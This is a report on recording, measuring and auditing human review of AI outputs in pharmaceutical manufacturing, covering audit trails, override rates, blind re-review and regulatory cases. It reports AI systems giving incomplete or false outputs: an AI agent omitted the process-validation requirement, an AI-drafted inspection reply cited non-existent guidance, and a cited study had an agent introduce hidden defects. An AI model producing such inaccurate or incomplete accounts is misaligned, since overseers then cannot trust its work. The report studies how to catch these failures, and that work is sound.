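Inspectors judge GMP records by the ALCOA+ data integrity principles. A record should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, and the plus sign stands for complete, consistent, enduring and available. Draft Chapter 4 adds "traceable" and calls the longer list ALCOA++.

PIC/S's draft defines "contemporaneous" to cover what someone decided and why, including "what influenced the decision at that time". A class that the model proposes on screen is such an influence, so the record should include it. The draft would also have firms treat all data on which they base quality decisions as raw data, meaning original records that they must protect. A system that overwrites the model's class with the reviewer's would destroy some of those data.

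The binding rules require less. Section 11.10 requires an audit trail that records the date and time of entries and actions that create, change or delete a record, and changes must not hide earlier information. It does not require a reason or a log of which documents someone opened. In the EU, according to ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version*, firms should consider audit trails based on risk under the current annex, while the draft would make them mandatory for systems that control processes or manage data. The draft would require the trail to record "all manual user interactions", which could include opening a log, although its glossary defines an audit trail only in terms of creating, modifying and deleting records.

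The table lists the fields that an acceptance record needs and the main basis for each.

| Field | Why the record needs it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Input and its source | An operator may add to a report later, so the record needs the exact text that the model received | "Original"; draft Chapter 4 on raw data |
| Model and version | The plant can find every affected decision if a version proves faulty | "Attributable", which covers systems as well as people |
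| Output and confidence | They show what influenced the reviewer and how the final class differs from the proposed one | "Contemporaneous" |
| Evidence consulted | It shows whether the reviewer had the facts needed to find an error | "Complete" |
| Decision | It separates acceptance, change, rejection and escalation, and keeps the earlier value | Section 11.10; draft Annex 11 on audit trails |
| Reason | A colleague can check it against the source data | "Contemporaneous"; draft Annex 11, for changes |
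| Identity | The plant can confirm that this person was qualified on that day | Sections 11.10 and 11.50 |
| Time | It shows whether the reviewer opened the evidence before or after deciding | Sections 11.10 and 11.50 |
| Meaning of the signature | It defines what the signer takes responsibility for | Section 11.50; draft Chapter 4 on signatures |

Draft Annex 22 would rule out models with variable outputs in critical work, so the plant could in principle reproduce an output from the first two fields. It should still store the output, because the old version may no longer run when someone asks to see the result. Under draft Chapter 4, firms would keep batch documentation for one year after the batch expires or five years after the Qualified Person certifies it, whichever is longer. For a medicine with a two-year shelf life, that usually means five years after certification.

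Section 11.70 in the eCFR requires a signature to be linked to its record so that nobody can copy it onto another record by ordinary means. Draft Annex 11 would add that a signed record must either be impossible to change or clearly appear as unsigned once changed. If the signed record includes the operator's report and the operator later adds that the tear was larger than first thought, the acceptance would lapse and the reviewer would have to review it again.

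Both texts make it easier to sign several records in a row. Under Part 11, a reviewer signing in one continuous session enters both signature components, such as a user name and password, for the first record, and only one of them for each later record. A reviewer can therefore sign forty reports by entering a password for each. A button that signs all forty at once would make it much harder to argue that the reviewer had considered each one.

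Section 11.50 lists review, approval, responsibility and authorship as examples of what a signature can mean, so the plant can define a more precise meaning. Unlike "approval", "Class adopted after comparison with the line's logs" describes what the signer did, so it can be true or false. Section 11.10 requires written policies that hold people accountable for actions under their electronic signatures, so a signer could face consequences if the statement is false.

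### One acceptance recorded in two ways

Suppose another glove tears at the imagined plant, which tests its gloves for leaks before and after each batch. This time an operator finds the tear in the morning test, before filling starts, replaces the glove and reports the deviation. The model proposes "minor", which is correct. The table shows two ways the reviewer might record the acceptance.

| Field | Nominal acceptance | Reviewable acceptance |
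|---|---|---|
| Input and its source | Deviation 412 | Deviation 412, report text as submitted on 3 March at 06:35 |
| Model and version | AI classifier | Deviation classifier 2.3, used under review procedure version 6 |
| Output and confidence | Minor | Minor, 0.94 |
| Evidence consulted | None recorded | Operator's report; glove leak tests and line log for 2 and 3 March; batch list |
| Decision | Accepted | Accepted as minor; reviewer had entered "minor" before seeing the output |
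| Reason | "Agree with AI classification" | "Old glove passed leak test after last batch, 2 March, 21:40. New glove passed at 06:20. Decontamination finished 09:10, first vial filled 09:45. No open vials between the two tests." |
| Identity | A. Meier, quality unit | A. Meier, quality unit |
| Time | 3 March 2027, 14:12 | Evidence opened from 14:05; signed 3 March 2027, 14:12 |
| Meaning of the signature | Approval | Class adopted after comparison with source data |

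Both records give the right class and include the name, time and meaning that section 11.50 requires. Meier may have made the same checks in both cases, but nobody else can tell from the first record, so the plant cannot defend that acceptance as more than nominal.

The first record would also fit the torn glove that the model wrongly classified as minor, with only the deviation number and time changed. The second would not, because that tear was found after filling had begun. A reviewer who looked up the last leak test would have seen that vials stood open between that test and the glove's replacement. They could not have written the final sentence of the reason, and would have had grounds to change the class to critical.

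A careless reviewer could still copy details from the operator's report to make a reason look thorough. A convincing reason therefore includes at least one relevant fact that is in neither the report nor the output, in this case the previous evening's leak test. A colleague can check it and the other times in a few minutes. Nobody can tell from the record whether Meier would have noticed something unexpected in the log, so the plant also needs to test its reviewers.

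### Copied reasons

Reviewers may object that requiring a reason for every acceptance produces copied text. A reviewer who has to justify forty acceptances a day will soon paste "Reviewed, agree" into every record. The records then look more complete, but the review is no more careful, and the typing takes time away from reading.

The objection is strong when the form asks an open question such as "Why do you agree?", because the same answer fits every case. Questions about facts are harder to answer by habit. For a glove replacement, the form could ask when the old glove last passed a leak test and whether any vials were open between that test and the replacement. A pasted answer would be wrong for most events, and a colleague could catch the error by checking the log.

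Neither the software nor a language model should fill in these answers, because the reviewer would then have a second output to accept instead of a reason to open the log. The plant will need different questions for each common type of event. It should also leave room for free text, since reviewers who only answer set questions may overlook a problem the questions don't cover.

Draft PIC/S Annex 11 has a similar rule that anyone who acknowledges a critical alarm should add a comment explaining why. The draft combines this with periodic reviews of whether people acknowledged alarms in time and took appropriate action. Compulsory reasons for accepting AI outputs need the same follow-up, because reviewers will soon notice if nobody reads what they write.

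The draft annex would require a reason when someone changes a value. If the system asks for a reason only then, overriding takes more work than accepting. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a similar extra step led participants to accept more wrong figures. The plant can avoid this imbalance by asking reviewers the same factual questions before every decision to accept or override.

### Full records or records scaled to risk

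Recording every acceptance in full is useful because nobody knows beforehand which one will matter. The main objection is the time it takes. At two minutes per report, the written answers for forty reports would take 80 minutes. Draft Chapter 4 would allow less detail in some records, since the detail needed for a complete record would depend on how critical the information is. Draft Annex 22 takes a similar approach to the extent of human review.

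However, people don't need to write most of the fields, because software can store the input, version, output, confidence score, documents opened, identity and time for every case at almost no cost. The company with the packaging site found its model's error by sorting classes by site, which requires only automatic fields like these. The plant should therefore keep the automatic fields for every output and scale only the part that people have to write.

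The plant should base that scale on facts that don't depend on the model's output, such as whether the event happened on a sterile line or whether product was exposed. It must not use the class the model proposes. If reviewers had to give reasons only for outputs of "major" or "critical", the most dangerous error, a critical event rated as minor, would be the least documented. The plant must not use the confidence score either, because a wrong output can have a high score.

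Suppose ten of the forty reports come from sterile filling, and the software picks three of the other thirty at random. Written answers for these 13 reports take 26 minutes, compared with 80 for all forty. The random selection matters because the plant may be wrong about where the risks lie. Reviewers should not know which reports it will include until they have decided on the class. This arrangement is better than requiring full written reasons for every report, provided the plant uses some of the saved time to read what reviewers write.

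### Documents drafted by AI

A generated procedure or specification needs different records, because a single signature covers many separate statements. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter issued in April, shows what can happen without a competent review. The company, a Michigan manufacturer of homeopathic medicines, had used AI agents to create specifications, procedures and master production records. The FDA found that it had failed to review them for accuracy and compliance. The company had also distributed products without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended result. When investigators pointed this out, the owner said she had not known of the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

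If the company resumes production, someone from its quality unit must review and clear any AI agent output or recommendation it uses for GMP work. The letter does not require the company to keep prompts or earlier drafts. The case is also extreme, since investigators found insects and filth in the building and batches released without microbiological tests, so it offers little guidance on how the FDA would treat a firm that reviewed its AI drafts poorly.

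Part 11 comes closest to a rule on keeping edits. Section 11.10 requires revision and change control for documentation about computer systems, including an audit trail of how the documents were developed and modified over time. This is relevant to firms that use language models to draft validation documents for their software. For other procedures, draft Chapter 4 would require revision histories, though it does not mention prompts.

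A plant should nevertheless keep five things with each AI-drafted document:

- the name and version of the model
- the prompts, which show what the author asked for and may reveal that they forgot to mention, say, that the product is sterile
- the source documents given to the model, with their version numbers
- the first draft, unedited, because the same prompt may produce a different text next time
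- a comparison of that draft with the approved version, showing who made each change

The comparison is limited evidence of review, because a draft with no changes may have been good or the reviewer may not have read it. A list that links each limit and critical step to its source is more useful evidence. For example, it could link a storage temperature to the stability study that supports it. The author can prepare this list, and the second person can check it against the sources. If the model supplies the references, both people need to open them, because a language model can cite a real document for a claim that the document does not contain.

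To find what is missing, reviewers need a list of required contents from a source other than the draft or the model that wrote it. As the Purolea case shows, someone who relies on an AI agent to learn what the law requires may not notice when the agent leaves a requirement out. The same model may repeat the omission when asked whether its draft is complete.

Draft PIC/S Chapter 4 provides a starting list for manufacturing instructions. It includes the location and main equipment, how to prepare the equipment, checks that nothing remains from the previous product, detailed processing steps, in-process controls with their limits, storage of unpackaged product where necessary, and special precautions. The reviewer can add steps from the previous version of the procedure and lessons from past deviations. An operator can then walk through the draft instructions at the line, which may reveal a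 missing step that looks unimportant on paper.

For each item on the list, the reviewer should record the page where the draft covers it or why it does not apply. In pharmacovigilance, the reviewer can make the list from the original report before opening the AI-written summary. If the report describes four adverse events and the summary describes three, the reviewer can see which one is missing. The list also stays in the record for anyone who later asks how the reviewer checked the summary.

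## Which measurements show that review works in routine use?

Good records let a colleague check a single acceptance, and an annual test shows how many errors reviewers catch when they know someone is testing them. A firm also needs to know how many wrong outputs its reviewers accept in an ordinary month. No system logs that number, because a missed error looks the same in the data as a correct acceptance.

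Where a firm has reduced its testing of a model, draft Annex 22 would have the firm monitor the operator's "consistent performance". The draft does not define this phrase, which could mean that a reviewer decides the same way on the same report twice, that different reviewers decide alike, or that results stay steady from month to month. A team that accepted every output would meet all three standards. Monitoring consistency is useful only if the firm compares decisions with correct answers and checks that the detection rate stays high.

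The draft's comparison with "any other manual process" suggests rechecking a sample of accepted AI outputs, as plants do with vials that inspectors have passed. Plants sample these vials because an inspector's annual test is only a snapshot of performance, which is how *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)* describes the qualification of an inspection machine. Slides on the FDA website list an acceptance quality limit of 0.65 percent for visible particles, which is roughly the highest defect rate that a sampling plan should routinely let through. According to RAPS, the FDA considers stricter plans appropriate for some higher-risk products.

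### Why the override rate misleads

Most firms will start with the override rate because their software already records it. ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK data protection regulator, recommends logging overrides and the reasons for them. EDPS (2026), a checklist on automated decisions from the EU's data protection supervisor, lists override frequency and error detection rate as possible indicators of oversight.

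The override rate depends on the model's error rate *e*, the reviewers' detection rate *d*, and the share *f* of correct outputs they wrongly override.

Override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f

Missed error rate = e·(1 − d)

Very different teams can therefore have the same override rate. The table shows the expected results for two teams that each review 1,000 outputs and wrongly override 1 percent of the correct ones.

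| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate | 4% | 1.3% |
| Reviewers' detection rate | 30% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs | 40 | 13 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 12 | 11.7 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Total overrides | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Missed errors | 28 | 1.3 |

Team A misses more than twenty times as many errors as Team B. Checking whether overrides were justified would not reveal this difference, because about 56 percent of Team A's overrides and about 54 percent of Team B's were justified.

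Changes in the override rate over time are also ambiguous. Stockton and colleagues suggest that a firm might respond to a falling rate with more training or by giving the model more autonomy. These are opposite responses, and giving the model more autonomy would be dangerous if the rate had fallen because reviewers had stopped checking its outputs. The change may also be due to chance. If the expected number is 21.6 overrides per 1,000 outputs, a team will usually record between 13 and 31.

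*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on oversight of AI in software work, proposes comparing the override rate with the model's measured error rate. It argues that someone who never overrides a model known to make errors is not reviewing. That is reasonable over a long period, but a good reviewer can go a while without an override. If Team B's reviewers never changed a correct output, they would override only 1.17 percent of outputs. At that rate, it would take about 255 consecutive outputs without an override before chance became an unlikely explanation at the usual 5 percent level.

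*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that a high override rate does not prove good review either, and recommends that firms also examine individual cases. The changes people make can be a poor guide to what they noticed. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and marked 44 percent of planted errors and 10 percent of correct outputs as wrong. But they revised their own ratings in 21 percent of instances with a planted error and 17 percent with a correct output, so counting revisions would barely have shown that they could tell the two apart.

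Reviewers can also produce whatever override rate their managers want. If the target is at least 2 percent, they can reach it by changing harmless borderline cases. If managers treat overrides as delays, reviewers can accept more of the AI's outputs. A plant should therefore record the direction of each override. Twenty changes from "major" to "minor" mean something different from twenty in the other direction, although either set could be correct.

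The same problem affects model monitoring. Clause 10.3 of draft Annex 22 would have firms regularly monitor a model's performance in use. A firm that treats its reviewers' final decisions as the correct answers would calculate 97.8 percent accuracy for both models. The true accuracy is 96 percent for Team A's model and 98.7 percent for Team B's, so Team A's weaker reviewers make its model look better than it is.

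### Blind re-review of accepted outputs

The plant can tell the two teams apart by having a second qualified person classify a random sample of accepted reports from the source data. This person should see neither the model's output nor the first reviewer's decision. Adding some overridden reports to the sample prevents the second reviewer from assuming that a colleague accepted every proposed class.

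Team A accepts about 978 outputs, of which 28, or 2.9 percent, are wrong. If the second reviewer misses nothing, the chance of finding at least one error in a sample of 100 is:

1 − (1 − 0.029)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

For Team B, only 0.13 percent of accepted outputs are wrong, so the sample has about a 12 percent chance of containing at least one wrong output. At four minutes per report, the sample takes less than seven hours to review.

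The plant can also use the results to estimate the detection rate in routine work. Suppose Team A's sample of 100 acceptances contains three errors, which implies about 29 among all 978. If a check of the overrides confirms that 12 were right, the reviewers caught about 12 of 41 wrong outputs, or 29 percent. The estimate is rough, since three errors in 100 are compatible with a detection rate from about 13 to 66 percent. It is still more informative than an override rate, which is compatible with almost any detection rate.

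A sample without errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies a standard statistical rule to checks of AI-assisted work. After *k* checks with no errors, the highest error rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence is about 3/*k*. An error-free sample of 100 shows only that the rate is below about 3 percent, so it can't rule out Team A's 2.9 percent. To show a rate below 0.5 percent, the plant needs 598 error-free re-reviews, which would take about six months at 100 a month.

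Random samples also contain few of the most dangerous cases. At forty reports per working day, the imagined plant handles about 10,000 a year, of which three are critical. Even a random sample of 1,200 reports a year would miss all three critical ones in about two years out of three. The random sample therefore cannot replace rereading every sterile-line event accepted as minor. The plant should report the two results separately, because combining them without weighting would give sterile-line events too much influence on the overall rate.

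The re-review sample should include outputs with high confidence scores as well as low ones. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested whether language models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers in financial document work. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, confidence scored 0.52 for summaries of real filings. Sampling only low-confidence outputs would therefore leave many errors unexamined.

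The second reviewer may be wrong too. If that person catches only half of Team A's remaining errors, the chance of finding at least one in the sample falls from 95 to 76 percent. If both reviewers have learned the same mistaken rule about gloves, re-review will not reveal the mistake. Seeded errors can test both reviewers.

In Ahuja's study, the answer key classified one client wrongly, so the scoring marked two models as wrong when they were right and made a third look perfect because it had made the same mistake. All the automated checks passed, and Ahuja found the error only after noticing an implausible result. When two reviewers disagree, a third person should therefore settle the case from the source data, without assuming that the second reviewer is right.

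Re-review can also show whether the model has made the process worse. According to Pharmaceutical Online, a firm can apply draft Annex 22's "no decrease" standard only if it has measured how well people do the job now. The imagined plant could mix old reports, classified before it had the model, with recent ones and have the second reviewer classify them all. If 1 percent of the old decisions were wrong and 3 percent of the new ones are, review has not preserved the old standard. Samples of 100 from each period are too small to establish a difference of that size, so the plant would need several hundred from each.

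People can manipulate re-review, though less easily than the override rate. A manager could select easy cases, tell reviewers in advance which reports will be sampled, or dismiss errors as differences of opinion. To prevent this, software should draw the sample after acceptance, and the plant should keep the second reviewer's original answer even if a later discussion changes it.

### An error that appeared only by site

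Some errors are easier to find by comparing many outputs than by rereading them one at a time. The clearest published GxP example is the deviation classifier that the consultant Sachin Bhandari described in Pharmaceutical Online in November 2026. The tool read an incident description, asked the person reporting it a few questions, and proposed a risk class and text for the corrective and preventive action (the firm's plan to fix the problem and stop it from recurring). The quality team approved each classification, and each one looked reasonable.

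This is only one consultant's account, but a few months of data were useful because a small sample can lack high-risk deviations by chance. If 10 percent of deviations at comparable sites are high risk, a site with 20 deviations would have no high-risk ones about 12 percent of the time. With 60 deviations, the chance falls to 0.2 percent.

An unusual pattern at a site still needs an explanation. Packaging may really produce fewer high-risk events than sterile filling, so the firm should compare the site's results with those from before it used the model, then have someone reclassify a sample of the site's events without seeing the proposed classes. If the site accounts for a tenth of all acceptances and one in ten of its events is rated too low, a random sample of 100 from the whole company has a 63 percent chance of including at least one such error, which would probably look like an isolated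 mistake. A sample of 100 from the site alone would include about ten.

Firms can also use the subgroups that draft Annex 22 suggests for testing a model for trending. Clause 10.4 would have firms monitor whether inputs still fall within the range for which they tested the model. At the packaging site, counting the reports that contained none of the model's most important words might have signalled a problem before anyone had enough classifications to compare. For vial inspection, FDA's draft guidance *Inspection of Injectable Products for Visible Particulates* (2021) similarly recommends that manufacturers evaluate trends in the units they reject.

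Trending cannot find a fault that affects every subgroup equally, such as a model that underrates torn gloves at all sites. It can also produce false alarms. If a firm compares 20 subgroups with a 5 percent threshold for each, it has about a 64 percent chance of at least one alarm even when nothing is wrong. Fixing the subgroups in advance makes it harder to ignore an awkward result or merge a troublesome site with a larger one. Staff should still be free to investigate an unexpected pattern, provided they confirm it with new data or a blind re-review.

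### Review time, agreement and later corrections

Review time is most useful for identifying acceptances that were too fast to be real reviews. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is:

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and κ is the average time needed to find an error that is present. If κ is two minutes, a four-minute review has an 86 percent chance of finding the error, and a twelve-second review has about a 10 percent chance. The formula assumes the reviewer is looking where the error can be found. A reviewer who spends an hour reading only the operator's report will not find an alarm that appears only in the filling line's log.

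On-screen activity is also weak evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced defects without any visible failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others misread evidence of it, but a log would still have shown them working. Reviewers who know someone is timing them can also leave a report open while they do something else.

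The plant should therefore compare review times with those of people who passed its reviewer test, and count the reports waiting for review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes both measures. If many acceptances take less time than any competent reviewer needs, the plant has a problem even if it has not yet found an error, but normal times do not show that review is working.

Measuring agreement between reviewers can reveal unclear rules. If two qualified people classify the same reports without seeing the model's output and often disagree about damaged gloves, the plant probably needs to define the classes better. Agreement is much less informative after both have seen the output, whether the plant reports it as a percentage or as kappa, because both may have followed the model. Reviewers can also raise agreement by discussing cases before they answer, and a manager can raise it by choosing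 easy cases.

Later corrections, such as a deviation reopened after a customer complaint, are valuable because they show that review missed an error. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record how serious each defect in an AI-generated output was and whether someone found it during review, after review but before use, or after use. The imagined plant could adapt this format by changing the last two stages to "before batch certification" and "after certification".

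Most missed errors are never discovered. Suppose the plant later finds one in twenty of Team A's 28 missed errors, or 1.4 on average. With the 12 that reviewers caught, it would know of 13.4 errors and calculate a detection rate of 90 percent, when the true rate is 30 percent. The calculated rate would also rise if the plant reopened fewer cases and fall if it looked harder for errors, even if the reviewers performed no differently. The plant should therefore investigate later corrections, but it should not treat a low number of them as evidence that review works.

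### When to retrain, investigate or stop

The plant should decide in advance which results will trigger action, because people who want to keep a model running can explain away a single error. The ICO toolkit recommends setting the sampling method, sample size and tolerable error rate in the test plan, and reporting results to senior management. No regulator has set thresholds for reviewers of AI outputs in GxP work. The imagined plant could use the following triggers.

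| Signal | What to check first | Action |
|---|---|---|
| One non-critical error in 100 re-reviewed acceptances | Whether the source data contained the evidence and the reviewer opened it | Correct the record and discuss the case with the reviewer |
| Two or more errors in 100 | Whether they share a reviewer, event type, site or model version | Retrain if they come from one reviewer; investigate the model and procedure if several people missed the same kind |
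| A critical event accepted as minor | Which batches and similar acceptances it may affect | Hold those batches and stop proposing classes for that kind of event |
| Override rate outside its usual range | A blind sample from before and after the change | Retrain if detection has fallen; investigate if the model's error rate has changed |
| A subgroup with an unexpected pattern of classes | A blind sample from that subgroup | Stop using the model there if it is underrating events |
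| Many reviews below the minimum time | Workload and staffing | Reduce the queue; retrain only people who had enough time |
| An unapproved model version, or reports outside the intended use | When the problem began and which decisions it affected | Stop the affected use immediately |

The threshold of two errors separates the example teams fairly well. If the second reviewer misses nothing, Team A would reach the threshold in about 78 percent of samples and Team B in fewer than 1 percent. A single error is weaker evidence about the team, although it may be very serious for the batch.

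One critical miss justifies stronger action because other acceptances may also be wrong. *Effects of the Annex 1 draft on 100% inspection of Parenterals* describes a precedent in vial inspection: under the draft revision of the EU annex on sterile medicines, a critical defect found in a later sample of accepted containers would cast doubt on the earlier inspection. For the torn glove, the plant should reread other glove reports accepted since the last satisfactory re-review, including those handled by other reviewers. If all the reviewers made the same mistake, retraining only the first would not fix the cause.

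Retraining is often the easiest response to record, but the EDPS checklist calls for a root-cause analysis after failures. If the model underrates a new type of event, the plant has to investigate the model even when a good reviewer catches most of its errors.

Models can also deteriorate without triggering an alarm. In Med Device Online's *CSV Assumes The AI System Sits Still*, Bhandari describes an approved validation file for a model that had been retrained twice since approval, with no change control and no logged errors. Reviewers would have seen no difference in the screen or the form they signed. The software should therefore automatically compare the running version with the approved one, without waiting for the override rate to change.

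A plant should also measure review again after an approved improvement to a model, because reviewers may check less carefully when they learn that it has become more accurate. In Lijo's mathematical model, workers weigh checking time against the harm from missed errors. They check less as the AI improves, and the rate of missed errors stays the same until checking is no longer worthwhile. Lijo has not tested that prediction on people, but a plant should not assume that halving the AI's error rate will halve the number of missed errors.

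The plant can keep production running while the software stops proposing classes for one site or type of event and people classify those reports from the source data. It needs enough staff who can still do this, or managers will hesitate to stop the model when they should. The plant should test the corrected model on cases like those that exposed the fault before restarting it, and re-review a larger sample of accepted classifications in the first weeks afterward.

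## What do inspectors and auditors look for?

Inspectors work for regulators, and auditors work for the company itself or for one of its customers. Both have a few days to judge thousands of acceptances, using records, computer systems and conversations with staff. Regulators have published very little on how to do this when a model proposed the result. Their most specific statements are a US warning letter about documents that nobody reviewed and a UK notice about AI-written replies to inspection findings.

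### The Purolea warning letter

A warning letter is a public document in which the FDA lists a firm's significant violations and asks for corrections. FDA investigators inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan maker of homeopathic medicines, from 28 to 30 October 2025, and the agency sent the firm a warning letter on 2 April 2026. The letter discusses inappropriate use of AI under its own heading.

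The firm used AI agents to write its specifications, procedures and production records, but did not check these documents for accuracy and compliance with GMP. The FDA found that this violated section 211.22(c), which covers the quality unit's approval of procedures and specifications. The agency did not need a new rule, since it could apply this provision, which is decades older than language models.

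The agency also described "overreliance" on AI. As an example, it cited the owner's reply that her AI agent had never told her about process validation, which section 211.100 requires.

The FDA told one firm, in instructions on using AI agents that write documents, that if production resumes, an authorised human from the quality unit must clear any AI output used in GMP work. It gave procedures and specifications only as examples, so the instruction could also cover a deviation class proposed by AI. Because the FDA was addressing the use of document-writing agents, it probably did not mean that a person must clear each verdict of an AI system that inspects vials, though the wording might literally require this.

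Purolea's failures went beyond its use of AI. The quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release, and the firm had not properly tested its ingredients for identity, purity or strength. The FDA advised the firm to hire a consultant to audit its entire operation. Kalie Richardson, an attorney quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), thought that nobody at the firm knew enough about GMP to see that the AI was wrong. She also noted that the FDA had not addressed the firm's inputs to the AI.

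The FDA therefore did not have to judge the quality of a review. It did not say what a reviewer must know, how much evidence of review is enough, or whether a firm violates section 211.22(c) when a qualified person carefully reviews a draft but misses an error.

At a competent plant, an inspector may be able to avoid those questions. If the plant recorded a torn glove as a minor event, the inspector can cite the missing investigation under section 211.192 without proving that the reviewer was careless. Such a finding need not mention AI, so the number of letters that mention AI may understate how often poor review of AI outputs leads to violations.

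### Other enforcement and the UK notice

The Purolea letter was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). BioProcess Online (2026) describes an earlier letter, sent to Exer Labs in February 2025, about an AI-based device that the company had marketed without going through the proper regulatory route. As of early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have published another letter about the review of AI outputs.

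After an inspection, a firm must explain in writing how it will correct each deficiency. Some firms now draft these replies with AI, and the UK regulator, MHRA, has received some that were poorly reviewed. Its *Use of AI for GXP inspection responses* (2026) describes one reply of more than 90 pages that did not address the deficiencies. Another reply, about a serious deficiency that affected patient safety, cited guidance that did not exist. Specialists from several fields spent more than 20 hours checking it, instead of the usual four or so.

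The MHRA does not object to firms using AI to draft replies, but it expects every reply to be accurate, verifiable, supported by evidence and appropriate to the regulatory context. Suitably experienced people should review each reply, and someone with authority should sign it. Disclosing the use of AI is optional, but inspectors will view it positively. If a reply is inaccurate, incomplete or too wordy, the agency may reject it, treat the firm as a higher inspection risk or refer the firm to its Inspection Action Group.

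The MHRA's notice lists warning signs of inadequate verification, including non-existent references, generic language and a lack of detail specific to the organisation. These signs concern replies to inspectors, and the MHRA has not said it will apply them to the daily acceptance of AI-informed decisions. They are still useful there because a reviewer who writes "routine replacement" under forty different events shows the same lack of detail.

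### From the Danish questions to draft Annex 22

In March 2021, the Danish Medicines Agency published *Suggested criteria for using AI/ML algorithms in GxP*, a draft list of questions that firms could expect about their models. The agency noted that no legislation directly addressed these models at the time. The list covered critical uses of models that were trained on labelled examples and were no longer learning.

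Ib Alstrup, one of the agency's inspectors, wrote the list, *Questions to critical GxP AI/ML applications* (2021). Ten of its 16 questions concern data, such as how the firm kept test data separate from training data and who verified the correct answers. Most of the rest concern error rates and how to interpret them. Alstrup touches on daily review only in the last question, which is about when, if ever, an outcome would "require human interaction". Alstrup does not ask who that human would be, what they would know or how often they would catch an error.

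This fitted his approach to inspection at the time. In a talk that September, *Digital Tools in Clinical Trials* (Alstrup, 2021), he advised inspectors to focus on the test and its data and treat the model as a black box. He reported that 15 of the 20 largest pharmaceutical companies had commented on the list. Several of his questions reappear as provisions in draft Annex 22. EMA listed him as the drafting group's rapporteur at its June 2026 workshop.

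By December 2025, Alstrup was also discussing the weaknesses of human review. McGhee (2026), in *Innovation and Regulation*, summarises a talk in which Alstrup set out three options for language models in critical work: keep the ban, allow them with human review, or rely on technical safeguards. Alstrup asked how effectively people could review large volumes of AI-generated content, since they become less vigilant when outputs are usually right. No regulator has checked the summary. A firm that prepared only for Alstrup's 2021 questions would have extensive documentation of its model but almost none about its reviewers.

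### Pharmacovigilance and clinical trials

Pharmacovigilance inspectors have not published a list of questions about AI review. In June 2026, industry representatives told EMA they wanted its planned guidance to cover expectations for these inspections, so companies evidently find the existing texts unclear. Inspectors have already begun to examine the use of AI. The programme entry for *AI in Pharmacovigilance Inspections*, at European Drug Safety & AI 2026, announced a session on what EMA and the Austrian agency AGES examined in 2025, including AI used to handle case reports and search the literature, but gives no findings.

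Alstrup's 2021 talk listed what inspectors commonly examine in digital tools used in clinical trials, including access rights, electronic signatures, changes to data, audit trails and backups. An inspector can use these to establish who accepted an output and when. To find out whether that person could have noticed an error, the inspector also has to compare the output with its source.

In pharmacovigilance, that comparison should start with the original report, so that the inspector also finds side effects the model left out.

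### An audit of the imagined plant

No GxP regulator appears to have published a procedure for auditing decisions to accept AI outputs, so the audit described below is inferred from general duties. Its checks on training, access and investigations are based on binding rules, but no rule prescribes how to sample acceptances, compare review times or question a reviewer about an override.

The auditor first asks for the model's intended use, the review procedure and a list of every deviation from the past year, showing the proposed class, final class, reviewer and time for each. Staff export the list while the auditor watches. If the plant recorded 10,000 deviations and the list has 9,940, the auditor asks how the other 60 were classified. They may have arrived while the model was switched off, or someone may have closed them outside the procedure.

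**Choosing the acceptances.** The auditor, not the plant, picks the cases. If tracing one acceptance takes 20 minutes, an eight-hour day is enough for 24. Suppose 3 percent of all acceptances are wrong, but 10 percent of those about damaged gloves are. A random sample of 24 has a 52 percent chance of containing at least one error, while a sample of 24 glove reports has a 92 percent chance:

1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%

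1 − 0.90²⁴ ≈ 92%

An auditor looking for dangerous errors should choose mostly sterile-line events that a reviewer accepted as minor. The auditor should also include a few random cases, because the plant may have prepared its glove reports especially well. This sample cannot be used to estimate the overall error rate, which the plant should already know from its own blind re-reviews.

The auditor traces the chosen reports to source data. One describes a small tear in a glove, a replacement and a restart. The model proposed "minor", and the reviewer accepted it with the reason "routine replacement". In the line's log, the auditor sees that filling began at 22:50 and stopped at 02:10. The glove had last passed a leak test at 22:05, so operators may have filled vials with a torn glove for the full three hours and twenty minutes.

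The auditor tells the plant at once, before writing a report, because the batch may already be on its way to hospitals. The plant can then find and hold the stock, inform the Qualified Person and reread other glove reports.

The auditor also starts from source records and checks whether the deviation reports account for them. If the storeroom issued 14 gloves for the line in six months and the deviation reports account for 11, the other three need an explanation. They may have been issued for scheduled maintenance. If they replaced gloves with tears that nobody reported, the model had no data on those tears and no reviewer could have corrected its output.

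Inspectors and auditors compare the times in the audit trail with the work the reviewer claims to have done. Here, the audit trail shows that the reviewer opened the torn-glove report 25 seconds before signing it and never opened the line's log. That afternoon the reviewer signed 40 reports in 80 minutes. People who passed the plant's reviewer test would need twice as long for the same number.

The average of two minutes could also combine two kinds of review. Ten reports at six minutes each and thirty at 40 seconds each take 80 minutes, the same as forty reports at two minutes each. The auditor should therefore check the individual times to see which reports got more attention. Reviewing ten sterile-line events carefully and thirty blocked printers quickly might be sensible, if the procedure allows it, but in this case the glove report was among those reviewed quickly.

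If the system does not log which documents a user opens, the auditor can compare signature times with shift rosters, door records or meeting schedules. For example, a reviewer who signed twelve acceptances during a training session was probably not reading the documents.

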